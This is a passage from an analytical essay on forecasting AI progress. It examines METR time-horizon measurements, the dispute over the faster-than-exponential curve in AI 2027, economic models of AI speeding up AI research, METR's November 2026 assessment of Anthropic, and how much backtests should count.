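The kink suggests another candidate curve, an exponential that switches to a faster one. The author considered fitting a line with a break in it to the combined data but did not, because the computation takes so long. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) puts the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Either steady acceleration or a single increase in the growth rate during 2024 would produce this sequence. In the second case, the 2024 figure would mix the old and new rates.

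These explanations imply different forecasts. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimated that task length was growing about tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months, compared with threefold a year before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute spending. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that METR's November 2026 update gives the same doubling time, so the slowdown had not appeared by then.

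### The faster-than-exponential curve in AI 2027

The best-known dispute about the curve's shape concerns *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025 with a model of when AI would match the best human programmers. In June 2025, *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by the computational physicist titotal, examined the model's equations and code.

The model gave 40 to 45 per cent weight to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. With an 80 per cent horizon of 15 minutes and a first doubling time of 4.5 months, the later doublings take 4.05 months, 3.65 months and so on. Adding up the series gives the horizon after *t* months:

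15 minutes × (1 − *t*/45)^(−6.58).

If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, the horizon reaches about 9,900 hours after 36 months, or five years of full-time work. An exponential with the same start reaches 64 hours. The shrinking doubling times make the horizon infinite at 45 months, which is the first doubling time divided by the reduction per doubling (4.5 / 0.1). That date therefore depends heavily on a percentage that the forecasters set without any uncertainty. A reduction of 8 per cent would move it to 56 months, and 15 per cent would move it to 30.

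titotal pointed out that the starting horizon does not affect this date at all. A Reddit user changed the start from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely arrival date for the superhuman programmer was still 2026.

The model's developers replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because they think the ease of each doubling depends on how capable AI already is. Fifteen nanoseconds is about 36 doublings below 15 minutes. If each earlier doubling took longer by the same rule, the first would take about 16 years, and reaching 15 minutes would take about 160 years. This answers the objection to the equation, but it also means the starting horizon and the doubling time can't vary independently in a simulation.

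#### The match with earlier data

titotal also ran the model backwards from 2025. The superexponential curve matched the measured horizons badly, and the nominally exponential one was closer but still not good. Both bent more than their names suggest because the model also let AI speed up research.

The forecasters attributed much of the mismatch to a bug in how the code calculated that speed-up. After they fixed it, the superexponential curve matched the past much better and the exponential one matched the earliest points worse. They acknowledged that the improved match was partly luck, since they had not run this check before publishing. Fixing the bug moved the median forecast back by nine months. In total, the corrections that titotal and another critic prompted moved one forecaster's median from August 2027 to November 2029. Running the model backwards helped find a mistake, but the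 good match afterwards is weak evidence for the curve.

In another of titotal's tests, two accelerating curves with three fitted parameters each followed METR's data almost equally closely. The AI 2027 curve, refitted so that each doubling takes 8.4 per cent less time than the last, reaches an infinite task length by 2030. The other curve reaches a few months by then. AI 2027's authors agreed with titotal that many curves fit the data.

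Another problem was that the authors had widely shared a graph whose curve did not come from the model. They had compared new AI results with this curve and described the results as consistent with the forecast. They later apologised and published actual model runs beside the curve.

#### Arguments about the shape

The data can't settle which growth curve is right, so the case for faster-than-exponential growth rests mainly on two conceptual arguments. The first is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, and reaching one with finite resources requires faster-than-exponential growth at some point. The second is that longer tasks depend more on general skills such as planning and correcting mistakes, so an AI that can manage a one-month project may need to learn little more to manage a two-month one.

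titotal doubts both. An AI could fail more often as tasks get longer, however capable it is, and its horizon would then stay finite. Year-long projects may also demand experience that short ones don't, and there are far fewer worked examples of them to learn from.

The infinite-horizon argument is the stronger of the two for the distant future, but it doesn't establish when the acceleration starts. A curve could stay exponential until the horizon reaches several years, then bend upwards. The forecasters still concluded that they should have given acceleration a probability above 45 per cent. Their newer model keeps the same kind of curve, and METR warned in a January note that changing how strongly it bends can move the predicted arrival of the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

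### Ceilings that later AI models passed

Forecasters who fit an S-curve have to estimate its ceiling, and a small error in the latest measurement can produce a ceiling where none exists. Suppose the true horizon is 2, 4, 8 and then 16 hours in successive periods, but the third is measured as 6. An S-curve through 2, 4 and 6 has a ceiling of 8 hours and predicts 7.2 for the next period, when the true horizon is 16. The 25 per cent measurement error behind this false ceiling is small compared with METR's usual error bars.

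The AI 2027 forecast also used an S-curve, for scores on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. The forecasters predicted when AI would reach 1.5, their estimate of the best human score, and assumed a maximum of 2.0. They reported that using maxima between 1.75 and 2.25 made little difference. titotal replied that all of these are above 1.5, and that AI would never reach the target if the maximum were 1.4. When titotal let the data determine the maximum, the fitted curve implied that AI was already close to that maximum.

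Later results make that fitted maximum look far too low. On four RE-Bench tasks, METR's March note gives success rates of 0, 25, 25 and 50 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5, and 100, 100, 86 and 100 per cent for its successor, Claude Opus 4.6. These pass rates are a different measure from the averaged score in the forecast, but such large gains would be surprising if AI had nearly reached the benchmark's maximum in early 2025. titotal had offered the fit to show that the data could not determine the maximum, and did not believe the fitted value. The AI Futures Project defended using judgement to set a maximum but dropped RE-Bench from its next model.

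Time horizons have also passed several possible ceilings. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports METR's estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, twice the estimate for GPT-5.2 two months earlier. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (fasterplease) gives a figure of roughly 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. Faisal, citing The Information, writes that by November models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. An S-curve that levels off at 10 or 20 hours has therefore failed, but these horizons are still too short to properly test one that levels off at several hundred hours, like the saturating curve in the reanalysis.

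### How uncertain the latest points are

The newest measurements should be the most useful for choosing a curve, because the curves differ most at the end, but they are also the least certain. The 95 per cent interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. Lee explains that METR needs tasks a model fails as well as tasks it passes, and Opus 4.6 passed some of the hardest ones, which left little evidence for an upper limit. The apparent acceleration in early 2026 could therefore have been real or a statistical artefact.

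METR's March note also shows how much the estimate depends on choices in the analysis:

| Change to the analysis | Effect on Opus 4.6's 50 per cent horizon of 12 hours |
|---|---|
| Count every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes as a success | Falls to 9 hours |
| Use only the tasks that METR has kept private | Falls to 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Use another reasonable curve for success against length | Falls by up to about 35% |
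| Correct for errors in the task lengths | Falls by perhaps 30%, with 0 to 60% possible |

The first row looks paradoxical because better results produce a shorter 50 per cent horizon. A few failures on very easy tasks make the logistic curve slope gently, so it falls to 50 per cent only at a longer task length. Without those failures, the curve is steeper and crosses 50 per cent at a shorter task length, while the 80 per cent horizon nearly doubles to over two hours.

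The task lengths are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80 per cent of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80 per cent of researchers' guesses within a factor of four. Many of the tasks listed as longest are probably shorter than estimated, which exaggerates the horizons of the strongest AI models.

As with estimates of training compute, an error of the same percentage for every model would not affect the growth rate, but several of these errors affect recent models most. Using only private tasks changes most models' horizons by 5 to 10 per cent, but lowers that of Opus 4.6 by 40 per cent, from the published 12 hours to 7.2. If GPT-5.2's horizon was six hours, a 4.3-month doubling time predicts about 8.3 hours for Opus 4.6, two months later. The published figure is above this prediction and the private-task figure is below it, so the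 choice of tasks can determine whether growth appears to speed up or slow down.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) uses data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models to replace the assumed straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve. Difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30, then climbs steadily. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

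This probably strengthens the case that progress sped up. By Lee's figures, the best horizon rose from 4 minutes with GPT-4 in March 2023 to 40 minutes with o1 in December 2024, doubling about every 6.3 months. It then rose to 12 hours by February 2026, doubling about every 3.4 months. If much of the earlier stretch was easy, underlying ability must have accelerated more than the horizons did. The conclusion depends on the lengths of the long tasks, most of which nobody has timed. METR warned in its January note that a systematic error in these lengths could distort the apparent acceleration of 2025.

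#### The November 2026 update

METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks to its task set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) state in the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

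The reported doubling time of 3.6 months is just below the reanalysis's 95 per cent interval for exponential growth (3.7 to 5.1 months), which slightly favours acceleration. But the tasks changed between the two estimates, which may explain some of the difference.

Records of real work offer a separate check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026 its agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. Treating each group as tasks of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, METR's logistic formula gives these rough horizons:

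| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80 per cent horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50 per cent horizon is far shorter than METR's, but it doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's. The 80 per cent horizon barely grew. Estimating it requires extrapolating to tasks shorter than any in the two groups, so the exact figures are unreliable. They are still consistent with Naam's argument in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's real-world horizon at 80 per cent success grew much more slowly from June to October than AI 2027 or extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. A curve that fits one success rate or one kind of task may have the wrong shape for another.

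### Observations that would separate the curves

Collecting data for longer would help most in choosing between the curves, as long as horizons can still be measured as they grow. The table extends three curves from a horizon of 12 hours. The exponential doubles every 4.3 months. The S-curve has a ceiling of 1,000 hours. The accelerating curve also starts with a doubling time of 4.3 months, but each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before.

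| Months later | S-curve | Exponential | Accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 78 hours | 83 hours | 103 hours |
| 18 | 181 hours | 218 hours | 425 hours |
| 24 | 368 hours | 575 hours | 2,590 hours |
| 30 | 605 hours | 1,510 hours | 31,400 hours |

After a year, the highest forecast is a third above the lowest, well within the error for a single AI model. After two years, the accelerating curve is 4.5 times as high as the exponential. The S-curve diverges more slowly and is still within a factor of two of the exponential.

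But by then the horizons would be hundreds of hours long, and the task set METR used in March had no tasks longer than 30 hours. If β is 0.7, an AI model with a horizon of 50 hours would pass 59 per cent of 30-hour tasks, and one with a horizon of 100 hours would pass 70 per cent. With ten such tasks, the standard error is about 15 percentage points, so METR could not tell the two models apart. Reducing the standard error to half the 11-point difference would take about 75 tasks.

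Longer tasks would make the growth curves easier to tell apart, but they are expensive to time. Another METR study valued skilled work at $150 an hour. At that rate, having three people each spend 167 working hours on a one-month task would cost about $75,000, and 75 such tasks would cost $5.6 million. If METR estimates the lengths instead, a tendency to overestimate the longest tasks could look like acceleration.

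Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the existing tasks are still more than hard enough to measure progress at 80 or 95 per cent success. Raising the success threshold is a reasonable way to get more use out of them, since the 80 per cent horizon of Opus 4.6 was only a little over an hour. But METR fits just two numbers per AI model, so its 80 per cent figure is not an independent measurement, and measuring horizons at higher success rates takes many more tasks. METR estimates that a 99 per cent horizon would require about 300 very varied tasks in each range of lengths, with almost no faulty ones.

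Graded scores can keep rising as AI improves, even after models would have passed a pass/fail test. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes one such score, METR's "expenditure horizon", which is the budget at which an AI and a person achieve the same improvement. In a trial on speeding up the training of a small language model, six AI models had horizons between $0 and $3,300. Six models on one project are too few to show a trend.

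Using release dates can also make growth look faster than it was. titotal notes that companies may have shortened the delay between finishing a model and releasing it, from about seven months for GPT-4 to one month for a more recent model. Two models finished a year apart would then be released only six months apart, and growth would look twice as fast as it was. Plotting horizons against completion dates would remove this effect, but companies rarely publish those dates.

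## Testing models in which AI speeds up AI research

The accelerating curves for time horizons bend upwards because forecasters chose equations with that shape. In other models, the curve bends because better AI helps with AI research, so each improvement brings the next one sooner. These models are hard to backtest because AI did little of this research until about 2025, and most of the record is older than that.

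### Weak and strong feedback from the same past

Let *S* be software efficiency, another name for algorithmic efficiency, and let *R* be the whole research input, including labour as well as experimental compute. The equation that Whitfill and colleagues used to forecast a compute slowdown then becomes

growth rate of *S* = *c* × *R*^λ × *S*^(−β).

Here *c* is a constant, λ again measures how much progress extra research brings, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

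In the long run, *S* grows λ/β times as fast as *R*, so we can determine only the ratio of λ to β from steady growth. If *S* has grown 1.2 times as fast as *R*, λ and β could be 0.6 and 0.5, or 1.2 and 1.0.

The difference matters once AI does all the research. Doubling software efficiency then lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so *R* becomes proportional to *S*, and the growth rate becomes proportional to *S*^(λ−β). The table assumes that *S* is growing threefold a year when this begins.

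| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 | λ = 1.2, β = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Past growth of *S* relative to *R* | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Rise in the growth rate after a tenfold gain in *S* | 1.26-fold | 1.58-fold |
| Rise in the growth rate after a thousandfold gain | 2.0-fold | 4.0-fold |
| Years to a thousandfold gain | 4.5 | 3.4 |
| Years to a millionfold gain | 6.8 | 4.3 |

Without feedback, the two gains would take 6.3 and 12.6 years. Progress would accelerate under both settings because λ exceeds β in each. If the forecaster has measured *R* correctly, the past ratio therefore determines whether progress would accelerate, but not how strongly.

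A sudden change in research input could distinguish the two settings. If *R* doubled overnight, the growth rate would rise 1.5-fold with λ at 0.6 and 2.3-fold with λ at 1.2. In both cases, the growth rate would then drift back as improvements became harder to find, leaving *S* 2.3 times as high as it would have been without the doubling.

Theory can also narrow the range. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, cap λ at 1 because adding researchers who work in parallel may bring diminishing returns. With a ratio of 1.2, a tenfold gain in *S* could then multiply the growth rate by at most 1.47. But the cap is an assumption about research that data from steady growth cannot test.

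### Whether labour can replace experiments

Research also needs experimental compute. If chips are scarce, a thousand times as much labour may achieve little. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. With equal weights on labour *L* and experimental compute *X*, the research input is

*R* = [½*X*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

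The table shows how much *R* rises when labour increases and experimental compute stays the same.

| Elasticity of substitution | Labour doubles | Labour rises tenfold | Labour rises a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 1.47-fold | 4.6-fold | 330-fold |
| 1 | 1.41-fold | 3.2-fold | 32-fold |
| 0.5 | 1.33-fold | 1.8-fold | 2.0-fold |
| 0 | No rise | No rise | No rise |

When labour doubles, the top three rows are hard to tell apart. When it rises a thousandfold, they differ by a factor of 165.

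Whitfill and Wu work out when a feedback loop with a fixed supply of chips leads to explosive growth. If σ is above 1, growth becomes explosive when λ exceeds β. If σ is exactly 1, λ multiplied by labour's weight must exceed β. If σ is below 1, β must be negative, meaning that improvements become easier to find over time. They consider this fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers would then be enough to cause an explosion.

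The estimate of σ uses 27 annual observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that period. A company that can easily replace labour with compute should respond by buying much more compute per employee. The four companies did so, and the estimate of σ was 2.58.

But researchers may need experiments close in size to the largest current models. Those models have grown so much that each such experiment now costs more relative to wages, even though computation has become cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu counted these experiments instead of raw compute, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

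The data are too weak to choose between the two estimates. Whitfill and Wu had no annual figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company and year, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of large experiments constant. Their second regression also has training compute on both sides, which helps explain why it fits so closely.

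#### How close the answer may be

Even the middle case, with σ equal to 1, can go either way. Let *w* be labour's weight in research. Since past growth gives the ratio λ/β, the condition for acceleration becomes

*w* × growth of *S* > *w* × growth of staff + (1 − *w*) × growth of experimental compute.

Suppose compute has grown fourfold a year, staff 1.6-fold and software efficiency threefold, with all growth measured in logarithms. Labour's weight must then exceed 69 per cent for progress to accelerate. The previous discussion of compute slowdowns estimated that labour counts about twice as much as compute, which gives it a weight of 67 per cent, so progress would not accelerate. If efficiency has instead grown 3.5-fold a year, the threshold falls to 64 per cent and progress would accelerate. Published estimates of algorithmic progress differ by far more than the gap between threefold and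 3.5-fold.

Tasks that AI cannot yet do may cause another bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives the most that unlimited AI labour could add when AI can do a share α of research tasks and humans must do the rest. If σ now measures how easily one task can replace another, and is below 1, research capacity can rise by at most

1 / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ)).

With σ at 0.5, the speed-up is limited to fourfold when AI can do half the tasks, a hundredfold when it can do 90 per cent and ten-thousandfold when it can do 99 per cent. A modest speed-up at half automation therefore does not rule out a very large one later. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that data and training compute could also run short, which would weaken the feedback even if AI could do every research task.

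### A five-year revision with little new data

The AI Futures Model is the best-documented attempt to put these mechanisms into one forecast. The AI Futures Project published it in December 2025 to replace the models behind its AI 2027 scenario. It simulates progress in three stages:

1. AI automates coding, until a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding.
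2. AI acquires research taste, the skill of choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from them, until it matches the best human researcher.
3. AI improves itself without human researchers, either faster and faster or with diminishing returns.

The first version used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute fully automating coding would take. The forecasters chose many of the other parameters by judgement.

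The third stage depends on the balance between two opposing effects, as with λ and β. In the median case, if only research taste improved, each doubling of AI's contribution to research would take 20 per cent longer than the last. But in 38 per cent of simulations, the doublings became faster.

The new model moved the forecast for a superhuman coder, a milestone close to full coding automation, from January 2027 to December 2031. This compares the two models at their median parameters, with faster-than-exponential time horizons in both. The forecasters attribute the five years to four changes:

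| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| New parameter estimates, mostly for time horizons | 1 year |
| Smaller effect of AI on research before full coding automation | 2 years |
| Slower projected growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
| Treating experimental compute as a separate input | 1 year |

If the old model used exponential time horizons instead, its date was September 2028 and the delay was 3.25 years. Only about 0.6 of the five years came from data showing slower than expected growth in time horizons at 80 per cent success.

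Part of the two-year change came from correcting an assumption the forecasters had not realised they were making. In the old model, if AI doubled the pace of software research, software efficiency would grow twice as fast forever. This is equivalent to setting β to zero in the research equation. The forecasters could hardly have found the mistake by testing the model on older data, because AI had not yet raised research input that much for long enough.

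The rest of the two years came from lower estimates of how much AI would speed up AI research before it could code like the best humans. About half of that reduction came from fixing a bug, and the other half from interpolating more cautiously between current AI and the superhuman coder. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, moved his own median for full coding automation even later, from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and data shortages.

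### Three methods with most of their parts in common

By August 2026, the forecasters had two more ways to estimate the effective compute needed for full coding automation. One extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers, and the other extrapolates AI companies' revenue (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*).

The simplest version of the programming method assumes that the speed-up minus 1 grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months and a speed-up of 20 at full automation. The speed-up minus 1 must then rise from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 = 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and puts full automation in May 2028.

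The predicted date of full automation depends heavily on the current speed-up, which is hard to measure. Anthropic's staff reported a speed-up of about 4 in April, while a METR experiment suggested 1.04 to 1.2 and probably understated the benefit. Starting from 1.04 with the same doubling time, full automation would take 44 months instead of 21.

The three methods gave similar dates, which the forecasters found surprising and somewhat encouraging. This agreement is some evidence for the dates, since any one method could have produced an implausible answer. But the methods differed mainly in how they estimated one threshold, and they used the same projections of compute and staff and the same equations for how AI research improves software. Each forecaster also chose the inputs for all three methods. If the shared equations understated the feedback, all three dates would be too late.

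The forecasters' estimates differed by more than the methods' estimates seemed to. After the forecasters adjusted for factors outside the model, their median dates for full coding automation were November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Better evidence about feedback became available in November 2026, after METR staff had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic with access to internal benchmark scores, training data, surveys and about 15 interviews. According to the blog thezvi, which quotes their report at length, they concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

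The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that an earlier Anthropic document gave a figure of 1.7, and that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models.

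#### How METR estimated AI's share

The pace of progress can double for reasons other than AI. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but called this figure very uncertain.

Attributing the acceleration to AI relies partly on ruling out other causes. METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast transcript about recursive self-improvement, says that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. The timing also fits, because the pace changed around October 2025, when Claude became able to write code unaided for hours. Anthropic's own records show that Claude did almost none of the company's research work from start to finish in early 2026, but about a quarter by August, under human supervision.

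Staff reported much larger effects. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives an average of about 12 times normal productivity among users of the best internal model, twice what staff had reported a few months earlier. METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence. Staff put little effort into their answers, and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

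This is reasonable evidence that AI had become an important cause, but weaker evidence for the figure of 80 per cent. Timing cannot separate causes that changed together, and METR thinks other factors probably played a large role in late 2025. New training methods may be one of those factors. Epoch AI found that, after an initial jump, models trained to reason at length improved two to three times as fast as other models. A faster trend can therefore begin without AI doing more of the research.

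METR says it might also have overestimated the acceleration because growth was unusually slow between 2023 and 2025 and because the index favours tasks with answers that are easy to check. It may have underestimated the acceleration by giving too little weight to signs that growth was still speeding up, and to cases in which the index understated practical progress. uncutnews.ch's German reprint of METR's text, *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, contains the full list.

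#### A rival reading of the scores

The philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that the model Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that jump reduces the acceleration in the scores to about 1.4-fold. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that METR had based its conclusion mainly on evidence that Anthropic redacted, and that the scores were the only part left unredacted. METR also reanalysed the scores using other statistical methods, using other benchmarks and leaving out some models, and 80,000 Hours reports that nearly every version showed about a twofold acceleration.

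Such checks help guard against a single odd benchmark or model, but they don't remove a cause that affects all the versions. Outsiders also can't check the rest of the evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found informative. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who complained that the report "is missing too much". Ajeya Cotra of METR agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better concrete evidence. In KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing the causes could help others go faster.

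The AI research speed-up, the factor by which AI raises the pace of progress, depends on both of METR's uncertain estimates. The table measures AI's share in logarithms, so if the pace doubles and AI's share is 80 per cent, the speed-up is 2^0.8, or about 1.7.

| Total acceleration | Speed-up if AI accounts for half | Speed-up if AI accounts for 80 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | 1.2-fold | 1.3-fold |
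| 2-fold | 1.4-fold | 1.7-fold |
| 3-fold | 1.7-fold | 2.4-fold |

### Keeping only the simulations that match

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, also calculated that METR's estimates implied a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's distribution, the most aggressive of theirs, had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November at under 4 per cent. The model had failed on an important forecast, unless METR's estimates were much too high.

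They did not have time to rebuild the model, so they kept its equations and parameter distributions, ran the simulations and discarded those that did not match the new estimate. The remaining simulations gave a median arrival date of February 2027 for the superhuman AI researcher, an AI that can replace a company's human researchers.

Filtering is a legitimate way to update a forecast, but here it makes the forecast depend on a small and unusual part of the original distribution. Of 10,000 simulations, fewer than 400 would have reached 1.7, and fewer still would have been close to it. The forecasters had probably thought less carefully about these extreme combinations than about typical ones.

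The original parameter distributions also affect which simulations the filter selects. In the December 2025 version, 17 per cent of all simulations had a feedback loop at least as strong as in the AI 2027 model, compared with 35 per cent of those that produced a superhuman coder in 2027. This is partly because some parameters increase AI's effect both before and after full automation. The forecasters also assumed that when coding ability improves quickly, research taste tends to as well. Selecting simulations with a high speed-up today can therefore favour those with a faster takeoff later, but how much it does so depends on this untested assumption.

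#### Adding the speed-up in May

The speed-up at a single date is also weak evidence of how fast it is growing. When Lifland and colleagues also required simulations to show a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted dates moved later, because most simulations that reached 1.7 in November had been rising more steeply than from 1.2 to 1.7.

A simple extrapolation shows why. If the speed-up was 1.2 in May, its excess over 1 rose from 0.2 to 0.7 in six months, doubling every 3.3 months. If it was only 1.1 in May, the excess doubled every 2.1 months. If these trends continued, the speed-up would reach 5 after another eight months in the first case and five months in the second. The simulations are more complicated, but an earlier measurement constrains them in the same way.

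The May figure needs as much scrutiny as the November one. An error of 0.1 in a speed-up of 1.2 is half of the excess over 1, so it can change the estimated growth rate a lot.

Simpler methods gave later dates than the filtered model's February 2027. Extrapolating research taste in a straight line gave July or September 2027, depending on whether the forecasters allowed for uncertain parameters. Extrapolating the shares of research tasks that Anthropic had automated gave late 2027, and extrapolating staff members' reports of their own speed-up gave mid-2028. These methods leave out further acceleration from automation, so they should tend to give later dates. They also draw on overlapping evidence about Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

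Every forecaster in the group expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi reports that Lifland's median moved from about 2030 to 2027. thezvi put the chance of a 2027 arrival at somewhat under 50 per cent, and argued that forecasters should have changed their views months earlier, given what AI companies had already said about their internal progress.

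### Why the miss did not identify the mistake

Lifland and colleagues considered different parameter values and changes to the equations, but could not reach a strong conclusion about why the model had been wrong. The speed-up is a single number that several parts of the model can produce.

Suppose AI multiplies research labour by *m* and experimental compute is unchanged. If labour and compute combine with an elasticity of 1, the immediate speed-up is *m*^*x*, where *x* is λ multiplied by labour's weight. A 1.7-fold speed-up is compatible with all of these:

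| Increase in research labour from AI | Value of *x* | Speed-up from a further tenfold increase in labour |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 0.48 | 3.0-fold |
| 5-fold | 0.33 | 2.1-fold |
| 12-fold | 0.21 | 1.6-fold |

If AI has increased labour only threefold, then research responds strongly to labour, and a further tenfold increase would triple the pace of progress. If the increase is already twelvefold, as the staff polls suggest when taken literally, the same tenfold increase would raise the pace by only 64 per cent. These calculations ignore how quickly improvements become harder to find, which is also unknown.

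The filtered simulations can contain all three combinations. The most common one depends on the forecasters' original distributions, just as the choice of prior determined the answer in the early epidemic.

#### Davidson's reading of the feedback loop

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) separates the loop into stages and considers what METR's findings imply about each one. He also distinguishes the question of how soon AI will fully automate AI research from the question of whether progress will keep accelerating afterwards with a fixed supply of compute. He updated strongly towards earlier automation and more moderately towards continued acceleration.

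| Stage of the loop | Davidson's update |
|---|---|
| More capable AI supplies more research labour | Much stronger than he had thought |
| More labour increases total research effort | Slightly stronger |
| More effort produces more capable AI | A bit stronger |

The largest update is about labour, because Davidson had not expected a rise in Anthropic's capability scores worth about two years of ordinary progress to add so much research labour. But the updates depend on one another, so someone who doubts that AI supplied the extra labour has to explain the faster progress in another way, for example by concluding that research effort produces larger gains than expected. Davidson notes that they can avoid this only if other inputs, such as hiring or experimental compute, also sped up significantly. METR's published finding about training compute does not rule out a speed-up in experimental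 compute.

His smallest update, on whether labour can replace experiments, seems right. If extra labour achieved nothing without extra compute, AI assistance could not have sped up progress while compute grew at its old pace. So if METR's attribution is correct, the evidence counts against an elasticity near zero. It does not exclude an elasticity of 0.5, which allows a speed-up of up to twofold at a fixed level of compute, given equal weights and λ equal to 1. That limit is above the estimated 1.7, and larger weights on labour would raise it.

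Davidson also warns that progress might slow if many new algorithms work well only in larger training runs. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months but was not confident, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of several possible bottlenecks. Davidson concludes that the evidence favours accelerating progress, but not overwhelmingly, and that it "could still go either way".

### Measuring research labour directly

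An independent estimate of how much research labour AI supplies would rule out some of the parameter combinations that give the same speed-up. A randomised experiment is the obvious way to get one. In a study that began in August 2025, METR recruited 57 software developers, asked them to describe their tasks in advance, and randomly allowed or banned AI for each task. Comparing completion times should show the benefit of AI, but METR (2026) reported in February that wider use of AI had made the benefit harder to measure. One problem is that developers who expect AI to help them may not want to join an experiment that sometimes bans it, which would make the result underestimate the benefit.

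Records of code output avoid that problem, but interpreting them requires an assumption about how far code can substitute for other work. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and each project needs coding and other work in fixed proportions. Even if coding took no time, they could only double the number of projects, and therefore the amount of useful code. A discussion of a post by METR's Thomas Kwa makes this point. A larger increase would mean either that code can replace some of the other work or that much of the extra code has little value. To tell which, a company would need to track completed experiments and their results as well as lines of code.

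The most direct test would change the amount of AI assistance while keeping experimental compute the same. A company could randomly assign some research projects to use an older model for several months, then compare the work completed and the gains in efficiency. If a newer model tripled useful research work but raised the rate of improvement by 20 per cent, *x* would be about 0.17. If it raised the rate by 70 per cent, *x* would be about 0.48. These results would support very different forecasts, even if the company as a whole had sped up 1.7-fold in both cases.

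## Deciding how much a good past record should count

A backtest result supports a forecast only as far as the result was more probable under that forecast than under the alternatives. Bayes' theorem puts this in terms of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. If the ratio is 1, the result leaves the odds unchanged, no matter how closely the model matches past data.

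Suppose a model has two settings, one that forecasts a milestone in four years and one that forecasts it in ten. Both settings gave the observed past a probability of 0.8, while a rival model gave it 0.1.

| | Probability before the test | Probability of the observed past | Probability after the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, four-year setting | 25% | 0.8 | 44% |
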